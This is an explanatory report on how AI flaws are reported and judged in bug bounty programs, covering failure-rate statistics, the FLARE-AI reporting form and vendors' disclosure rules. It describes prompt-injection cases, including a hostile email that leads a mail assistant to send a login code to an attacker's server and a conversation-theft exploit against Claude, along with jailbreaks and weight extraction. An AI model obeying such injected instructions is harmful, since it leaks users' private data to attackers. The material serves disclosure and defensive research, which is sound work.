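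Shea-Blymyer submitted eight prompts with statistics for each. The reviewers replied that he was close to a $500 bounty but needed 20 different prompts, so he wrote 12 more. The report led to a warning in the model card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was not a substitute for a qualified professional.

OLMo's card contained no numerical promise about legal questions. To show the full method, suppose a developer promises in a model's card that the model will invent the contents of a nonexistent law in no more than 5 percent of answers. A researcher sees the model do this once, which could easily happen even if the promise holds. The table uses hypothetical figures to show how to turn that one answer into a flaw report.

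| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a user asks for a summary of a nonexistent state law, the model invents one more than 5% of the time |
| Inputs | 20 titles, picked at random from a list that combines states and subjects, after a check that no such laws exist |
| Trials | 25 new conversations per title, or 500 answers, all included in the report |
| Definition of failure | The answer describes what the law requires |
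| Measured rate | 140 failures, or 28% |
| Comparison with the promise | At 5%, the model would fail about 25 times; it failed 5.6 times as often |

The number of different titles matters more than the total number of answers, because 25 answers about one imaginary law reveal little about how the model handles another. Suppose the model failed in all 25 conversations for each of five titles and in one conversation for each of the other 15. Treating each title as one observation gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate of roughly 8 to 48 percent, compared with about 24 to 32 percent if every answer counted as independent evidence. The wider interval still lies above 5 percent, so the claim holds.

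With only eight titles, two of which reliably failed, the interval would run from about 3 to 65 percent. Even after hundreds of repeats, the researcher could not rule out the promised rate, so reviewers have good reason to ask for new prompts instead of more runs of the old ones.

The choice of inputs also limits what the rate means. Shea-Blymyer developed his prompts by trial and error, so his statistics show that OLMo would invent many different laws, but not how often it would fail on a typical lawyer's question. They were enough to justify a warning but would be weak evidence against a promised percentage. The hypothetical report avoids this problem by selecting titles at random from a list, although its result applies only to the kinds of titles on that list.

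An accurate overall rate can also hide a serious failure. If a test covers 20 groups of people equally, a model that refuses every toxic question about 19 of them and answers every one about the twentieth still has a 95 percent refusal rate. AI Village encouraged participants to look for such gaps. But a search across many groups will find some bad results by chance. If the true refusal rate is 95 percent for each of 30 groups, and a researcher asks 20 questions about each, about two groups will show three or more failures. Before reporting the worst group, the researcher should test it again with new questions.

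### What a failure rate leaves out

A failure rate shows that something is wrong but not which component is responsible. While processing reports, the DEF CON panel discovered that the event's software was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could ignore. Many participants were therefore measuring the effects of this design without knowing it. A fixed refusal would have stopped OLMo from answering any flagged request.

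A vendor can also resolve a flaw report by changing what it claims about a model, without changing the model. The new warning about legal advice in OLMo's model card did not make OLMo any less likely to invent a law, but McGregor and colleagues argue that it makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two known incidents in which lawyers filed court papers containing invented cases. That depends on lawyers reading the model card, and the paper offers no evidence that they do.

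The method also gives vendors a reason to promise less in their documentation, since nobody can show that a model departs from claims its vendor never made. McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers list the uses they support and treat all others as unsupported. They add that an organization unable to judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. These limits would reduce the reviewers' workload, but a vendor could also use them to dismiss reports about things its customers do every day.

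### FLARE-AI's form and routing

DEF CON participants knew where to send their reports, but researchers outside an organized event often don't, especially when a flaw affects several companies. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed standardized reports and a center to pass them to everyone affected. Some of the people behind these efforts then built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a public demo on July 1, 2026, with *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

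In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they asked for very different information. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven fields, while one run by the security nonprofit MITRE had 53. Most forms asked for the model's name but had no standard fields for its version or how the researcher had accessed it. Developers said they needed these details to fix flaws.

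FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the material, because even possessing it can be illegal. The other two answers determine which further questions appear.

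A short report needs six fields, including the affected system and the flaw's type, description and effects, while a full report can have up to 30. The optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw and a session identifier, which lets the vendor find the conversation in its logs. The identifier would be particularly useful for a suspected leak like the one in ChatGPT.

Statistical results are optional too, so a FLARE-AI report need not contain a failure rate. The system uses "flaw" more broadly than the DEF CON exercise did and accepts reports of anything from a single exploit to harm that has already happened. The paper's sample report, about an attack that extracts part of a model's weights, gives the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon" without a number of attempts. In a jailbreak report, the same word could mean 2 percent or 20 percent, and a triager would have to ask the reporter for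 the rate.

Once a report is complete, FLARE-AI uses its contents to suggest recipients, which can include the model's developer, government agencies and public databases of AI failures. The reporter decides who receives the report, or can download the file and send it themselves. The file is machine-readable, so a recipient's software can convert it to another format.

Sending one report to many organizations may conflict with a bug bounty's confidentiality rules, such as Bugcrowd's. A researcher who wants a reward would have to check those rules before sending the finding to a rival developer or a public database.

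### Testing and early use

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues showed early versions of FLARE-AI to 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Security researchers tried the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. They ran into unclear terms and questions they couldn't answer, so the team added definitions and an "unknown" option. In general, people who submit reports wanted fewer questions, while people who receive them wanted more detail.

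These sessions tested whether people could use the form, not whether it improves triage. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research how it affects the number of reports and the speed of handling them. Some of the security researchers also warned that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system.

At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organizations. The clearest sign of uptake is at the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that helps researchers and vendors coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to the center's reporting platform, VINCE, where specialists review reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers. This gives a researcher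 another way to reach a vendor when a platform triager has misunderstood a report, though the center could misunderstand it too.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, but that does not mean their bounty programs accept its reports in place of their own forms. HackerOne and Bugcrowd staff gave feedback, but the paper does not list either company among the organizations that helped build it.

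Knight's 2026 WIRED article, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, reports two concerns from Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence: a reporting system can attract a flood of minor complaints, and it needs the backing of a credible organization. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 could help with the second problem. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the office of Rep. Deborah Ross, describes a voluntary federal program for disclosing flaws in AI models. According to Knight, the bill would also require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop reporting standards and maintain a central database.

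### When measuring a rate is worth the work

Flaw reports are most useful for jailbreaks, biased answers, invented laws and other harms in the model's text, where the failure rate is often the main finding. But they take considerable work for both researchers and reviewers. At 20 seconds per answer, a researcher would need almost three hours to grade the 500 answers in the hypothetical report. A reviewer who checked only 50 would need about 17 minutes, more than half the time a HackerOne analyst has for an average report, and would still have to consider how the researcher chose the inputs. Automated grading could save time, but the scoring tools at DEF CON confused people more than they helped, according to McGregor and colleagues, who also needed experts in fields such as law. A platform may not have such experts.

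They recommend a reputation system to reduce the number of weak reports. A strict system might also have excluded useful contributors such as Farley, who was relatively new to language models when he arrived. Shea-Blymyer's winning report needed a second round, which a busy bounty program might not have offered.

Requiring a flaw report could do harm when the finding is a single severe exploit. A triager applying the DEF CON standard could reject Johann Rehberger's exploit, which stole conversations through Claude, as another example of a known failure mode because it depended on a prompt injection. Running 20 documents 25 times each would have measured how often Claude followed the injected instructions, but it would have added little to the case for fixing the sandbox that let the data out.

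Transluce evaluates AI systems, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* handles security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws separately. It treats a reproducible problem as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to cause concrete harm, and a specific fix is feasible. The security category also includes a few of the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as jailbreaks that work across many harmful topics. Most other problems with a model's conduct count as behavioral flaws.

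A program could use a similar division to decide when to ask for statistics. For a report of stolen data, it could accept one well-documented success and start the repair immediately. If the fix depended on changing the model's behavior, the vendor could measure the failure rate itself before and after the change, so the researcher would not have to collect hundreds of results while customers remained exposed.

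## How programs changed what a submission must contain

Most AI companies have no written rule on when a researcher should measure a failure rate, because their policies don't discuss AI flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 18 percent mentioned such flaws. Several large programs have since raised their standards of evidence, but many of the new rules target bulk reports written with AI and do little to address findings that vary between attempts.

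### What 264 vendors put in writing

The three University of Edinburgh researchers took their sample from product lists that Gartner, a technology research firm, published for nine AI categories. They counted only companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, excluding those that had merely added a chatbot to a website. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the 264 vendors. The other 168 had at least a contact address, and 48 of those mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

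Piao and colleagues divided the AI passages in these 48 policies into 422 units, each containing one idea. Two of the researchers independently labeled the same 100 units and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The first author then labeled the rest. The team traced older versions of the policies through the Internet Archive and the platforms' change logs, and used a script to pick out altered passages.

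One study found 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 vendors between December 2018 and August 2025. Of these changes, 38 percent expanded the scope and 19 percent added exclusions. Seven companies changed their policies in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025.

The earliest dates are less reliable. According to one passage in the paper, Asana, a maker of project management software, was accepting prompt injection reports in June 2020, but another passage gives the date as March 2020. Both dates look wrong, since the term "prompt injection" only came into use in September 2022. The growth after 2022 doesn't depend on this case.

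Some vendors explained why they excluded certain AI findings:

| Reason for exclusion | Vendors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little demonstrated impact | 8 | Asana excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact" |
| Expected model behavior | 7 | Skyscanner calls some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models" |
| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta excludes what "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
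| Low risk | 4 | GitHub accepts some risk in exchange for usability |
| No patch possible | 2 | OpenAI excludes issues that "cannot be fixed directly" |

These counts are small, and they don't show how often triagers use each reason. Piao and colleagues read policies but did not interview researchers or triagers, and they could not see the rules of private programs. Policies can also differ from practice. Cursor's policy did not mention AI flaws, but the company had fixed one that let a prompt injection run commands.

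Four of the nine vendors that most encouraged AI reports allowed otherwise excluded findings if they were reproducible or had a strong proof of concept. Microsoft's definition of one attack type required the input to produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", which, read literally, excludes an attack that works three times in ten.

The name a researcher gives a flaw also matters. Every policy that listed unauthorized data access accepted it. Ten policies accepted prompt injection and four excluded it, three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them, and one accepted hallucinations and six excluded them. These counts support naming a report after the unauthorized data access rather than the prompt injection that led to it.

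### Google's first AI rules and their replacement

Google published its first criteria for AI reports in October 2023. It ruled out hallucinations and harmful answers that anyone could already find online, and sent copyright complaints to a separate channel.

In its review of the 2024 reward program, Google counted more than 150 AI bug reports and wrote that one in six, or at least 25, had led to key improvements. That share isn't directly comparable with HackerOne's 25 percent share of valid reports, because a vendor can accept a report as valid without changing anything.

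In those years Google handled AI reports under its abuse program, which covered the harmful use of features that work as built. Piao and colleagues took their title from a sentence in the program's rules, and they cite the phrase as a reason vendors give for keeping content problems out of scope. In the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, however, the sentence is about product features in general, and the rules put abuse risks in scope and call for protections against exploitation at scale.

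In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a separate program. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the change made scope and reward amounts clearer. Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the new program incorporates researchers' feedback. The program excludes jailbreaks, alignment issues and prompt injections that affect only content, and directs such reports to each product's feedback tools.

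SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data. A single panel now reviews all rewards and pays the highest amount available under either the abuse or the security table. A prompt injection report can look like either misuse of a feature or a breach, and researchers no longer lose money if they file it under the lower-paying category.

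Google paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities in 2025, including $390,000 through the new program, according to heise online's *Google*. One event in Tokyo produced 70 valid reports and $400,000 in rewards, so the annual total depends heavily on invited researchers and is a poor measure of how ordinary submissions fare.

### Current rules compared

The table covers five companies' programs and the two largest platforms. Mozilla runs 0DIN, which pays for flaws in other companies' models. HackerOne's entries are advice to companies that run programs, while the other entries are rules or scope statements for researchers. An empty cell means the cited rules do not cover the point, though another document might.

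| Program and date | Repeat attempts or success rate | Model version and conversation record | Proof of impact on a victim | Separate channel for model behavior | Disclosure or use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI program, October 2025 | | | Highest rewards for changing a victim's account or data | Feedback tools in the product | |
| Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, revised October 20, 2026 | Reproducible on the latest version; no rate | Conversation ID | Must affect users other than the attacker | "AI derived harm" option in the reporting portal | |
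| Meta, undated | | | Must show a privacy or security issue, such as extracted training data | Feedback channels outside the bounty | |
| GitHub, undated | | | Working exploit that crosses a security boundary | | AI tools welcome if the researcher validates the output |
| 0DIN's *Program Scope*, undated | | Eligible models listed, most by version | | Pays for jailbreaks itself | |
| HackerOne, undated | | Programs should announce changes with a time and version | Higher pay for injections that expose private data | Fixed payments for defined safety failures | |
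| Bugcrowd, around March 2026 | | | | | Researcher answers for accuracy, whatever tool wrote the report |

None of the seven sets a minimum success rate or number of attempts, unlike OpenAI, which has a 50 percent threshold. They also don't require researchers to disclose their use of AI. Piao and colleagues found two vendors that addressed the subject, and quote a policy that requires disclosure.

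The table also lists no reproducibility rule for Meta, although Piao and colleagues quote one. Meta's current scope page applies a reproducibility test to mobile app crashes but includes no such test for language models. Meta may have dropped the wording or kept it in another document. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) says the company gave researchers more detail that year on which language model reports were in scope.

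### Rules that suit varying outputs

The most useful of these requirements for a nondeterministic finding is Microsoft's conversation ID, which a researcher gets by typing "/id" into Copilot. Engineers can use it to find the original exchange even if the attack fails when they retry it. At an event for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026, Microsoft also had researchers flag the reply with the "thumbs down" button and describe how they expected the system to behave. If Microsoft then closes a report as expected behavior, the researcher can contest the decision more easily because the description shows where the two sides disagree.

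The same Microsoft program still requires the flaw to be reproducible on the latest version of the product, but doesn't specify whether that means the version on the day of the report or the day of triage. If an update blocks the researcher's prompt between those days, the conversation ID proves that the attack worked, but a triager could still reject the report.

For safety problems, HackerOne suggests that a company define a "flag", such as an image containing blood, and pay a fixed amount to anyone who gets the model to produce it. It suggests this because many prompts can trigger the same problem. A flag also avoids arguments about success rates, since one recorded success is enough. The company still has to decide how many people it will pay for reaching the same flag with different prompts.

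0DIN lists models by version, which reduces confusion about which model a report covers. A triager can't reject a jailbreak of Claude 4.5 Opus because it fails on Claude 4.8 Opus, since the two are separate entries. For most products sold as a service, however, the vendor can change the model without changing its public name. 0DIN pays $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaks and up to $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior.

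One of Meta's rules makes it harder to measure how often a chatbot leaks personal data. Under Meta's *Terms & conditions*, a researcher who accidentally comes across another person's data must stop, tell Meta what they saw and delete it. Someone who saw a stranger's medical record in a chatbot's reply could not repeat the prompt 50 times to measure the rate. The rule protects privacy, but the researcher must then rely on Meta's logs or recreate the leak between two test accounts.

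### Microsoft's "Complete" reports

On October 20, Microsoft (2026) replaced the report-quality levels across its bounty programs with two ratings, Complete and Not Complete. A Complete report needs clear steps, a "reliable, minimized proof of concept", the type of flaw, a technical analysis that explains the root cause as far as possible, the affected version, the conditions for the attack, and its impact. According to Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, reports sent before 8 a.m. Pacific Time on October 20 stay under the old standard.

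In the Copilot program, a Complete report of critical information disclosure can earn $12,000, while a Not Complete one can earn $1,200, a tenth as much. At the Microsoft 365 Copilot event earlier in the year, the lowest quality level for the same type of flaw paid $2,000, a quarter of the $8,000 paid for the highest. The two programs cover different products, so the comparison is only approximate.

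Microsoft assesses a report as first submitted. It may ask for more information later, but a researcher can't count on the answer to restore a higher award. This is a risk with AI findings because, in several disputes, platform triagers asked for details after the report had arrived.

Microsoft's list doesn't give a number for "reliable". If it means that the attack works on every attempt, an attack that works 30 percent of the time fails the test, however severe it is. A researcher can get around this by supplying a script that opens a new conversation, runs the attack, checks a test server for a planted code, and repeats until the first success. If the script allows 15 attempts, such an attack has a 99.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Microsoft might not accept this as reliable, but an engineer would see the exploit work.

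Researchers should minimize an injected email before measuring how often the model obeys it, because shortening the text can raise or lower that rate. With a conventional bug, removing unnecessary steps doesn't change the result.

### Rules against bulk reports

Bugcrowd's rules have a different purpose. They address people who send large numbers of unchecked reports, which the company calls "sloptimism":

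- Bugcrowd permanently bans accounts that it identifies as "submission farming". An appeal requires proof of identity.
- It reviews any account with ten invalid reports in a row. If the cause is automated or AI-generated work without enough checking, it may suspend the account for 30 days.
- Anyone who reaches ten invalid reports has to verify their identity before submitting more.
- It penalizes the use of automation to claim common types of flaw when a program opens, before showing any impact.

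These rules can also affect careful researchers. Suppose a researcher reports only real attacks, each of which works 30 percent of the time, and a triager tries each one once. If Bugcrowd counts the failures as invalid reports, the researcher will accumulate ten invalid reports after about 14 submissions on average. Any given ten reports have a 3 percent chance of all being closed. A suspension is unlikely, because Bugcrowd would also have to find that the researcher hadn't checked the work. But the identity check would apply, and researchers who prefer to stay anonymous could lose access.

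GitHub tightened its standard of evidence without limiting accounts. It considers a report that something "could lead to" harm incomplete unless the researcher shows that it does. GitHub wants a short summary, steps with supporting evidence, and a statement of what an attacker can achieve. It closes reports in its listed ineligible categories as not applicable. It now rewards fixes for minor weaknesses with merchandise instead of money.

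GitHub's rule on who is responsible for hostile content matters more for AI findings. If a user chooses to give an AI tool a malicious file, GitHub attributes any resulting injection to the user's decision to trust the file. Under that rule, Johann Rehberger's theft of conversations through Claude would probably have been out of scope, even with a higher success rate, because it began with a victim asking Claude to summarize the attacker's document. GitHub does invite reports of attacks that bypass a real security control without requiring the user to trust malicious content.

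The rule is reasonable for code that a programmer downloads and runs, since running it is a decision to trust it. It is less reasonable for AI assistants, because people often ask them to summarize a document precisely because they haven't read it and don't yet know whether to trust it.

Google has made similar changes outside its AI program. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) says Google's open-source program no longer accepts AI-generated submissions, although the statement it quotes only demands "higher-quality proof". For Chrome, Google now prefers concise reports that contain "only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts", according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. A reproducer is a file or script that triggers the bug.

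That preference conflicts somewhat with the evidence needed to demonstrate an attack whose results vary. A triager could mistake a list of 100 attempts for padding. Giving only the totals in the report and attaching the individual results would satisfy both requirements.

### Which changes followed complaints

Some companies have explained why they changed their rules. For others, only the order of events suggests a cause.

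| Change | Date | Stated reason | Link to complaints or report volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's separate AI program | October 2025 | Clearer scope and rewards, with researchers' feedback | Documented, but without details of the feedback |
| Stronger proof in Google's open-source program | March 2026 | Poor AI-generated reports | Documented |
| Bugcrowd's suspensions and identity checks | Around March 2026 | A 334 percent rise in the queue | Documented |
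| GitHub's evidence standard | Undated | More reports without real impact | Documented |
| GitHub's public and private programs | July 2026 | A better experience for researchers | Reported by the press |
| Concise reports for Chrome | 2026 | AI makes long write-ups effortless | Documented |
| Microsoft's Complete rating | October 2026 | Clearer expectations and faster assessment | Timing only |

Cassell (2026) writes in *Next chapter* that GitHub's July restructuring was meant to give researchers a better experience. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, connects it to the volume of submissions. The two explanations are compatible, because fewer worthless reports would mean faster answers for everyone else.

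The case for a link at Microsoft is weaker. In August 2026 eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* described a dramatic rise in reports driven by AI, and the new rating followed two months later. But Microsoft attributes the change to the time its staff spend asking for missing information. It had also used the same two ratings in its program for .NET, a software development platform. SecurityWeek reports that a complete submission to that program needed a fully functional exploit.

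The table doesn't list a wrongly closed report about an AI product as a reason for any of the changes. Anthropic clarified its policy in May 2026, about six months after it reversed the closure of Rehberger's report, but again only the timing connects the two. Public disputes may have influenced some of these rules without any company acknowledging it. The documented pressure came from the number of reports, which helps explain why companies ask for working exploits in the new standards and don't mention repeat attempts.

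### A submission that meets the strictest rules

The example below uses the hypothetical mail assistant whose summaries can send a login code to an attacker. The researcher shortened the hostile email, settled on its final wording, and then ran a new batch of attempts. All figures are invented.

| Part | What the researcher writes | Rule it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Mail app loads images from any server, exposing inbox data in AI summaries | |
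| Summary | Information disclosure. Anyone who can email a user can obtain a login code from that user's inbox. | GitHub: short summary |
| Product tested | Web app version 8.2, default settings, model shown as "Assistant 3", November 16, 2026, 14:00 to 17:00 UTC | Microsoft: version and environment |
| Attack conditions | The attacker knows the victim's email address. The victim asks for an inbox summary, without opening the hostile email or clicking anything. | Microsoft: prerequisites |
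| Steps | Send the attached email and a separate message with a planted code to a test account. In a new conversation, enter "Summarize my inbox". Check the test server's log for the code. Repeat in up to 13 new conversations, or run the attached script. | Microsoft: reliable, minimized proof |
| Success rate | 31 of 100 new conversations; none of 50 without the hidden text. All results attached. | No rule in the comparison |
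| Test without an injection | Ask the assistant to insert an image from the test server. The server received a request in five of five attempts. | No rule in the comparison |
| Conversation record | IDs for all 155 conversations, with one success and one failure marked; video of the success | Microsoft: conversation ID |
| Root cause | The app requests every image address that the model writes. | Microsoft: technical analysis |
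| Expected behavior | The app should load images only from approved servers. | Microsoft: expected behavior |
| Impact | The planted code reached a server outside the victim's account. An attacker could use a real code to enter the victim's other accounts. | GitHub: demonstrated impact |
| Use of AI | A model drafted the script. The researcher checked it, ran every test and wrote this report. | The disclosure rule that Piao and colleagues quote |

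The limit of 13 attempts is based on the measured success rate of 31 in 100, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 22 to 41 percent. Even at 22 percent, a triager who makes 13 attempts has a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one success. If all 13 fail, the triager should ask whether the product has changed since November 16 before closing the report.

The planted code also keeps the test within Meta's rules on other people's data, because both the account and the code belong to the researcher.

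A GitHub triager could still argue that the user chose to feed the email to the assistant. The researcher's best reply would be to point to the attack conditions, in which a stranger put the message in the inbox and the victim only asked for a summary of their own mail. The attack's 31 percent success rate would still miss OpenAI's threshold, but the researcher could report the image loading, which worked in all five attempts, as a conventional security flaw.
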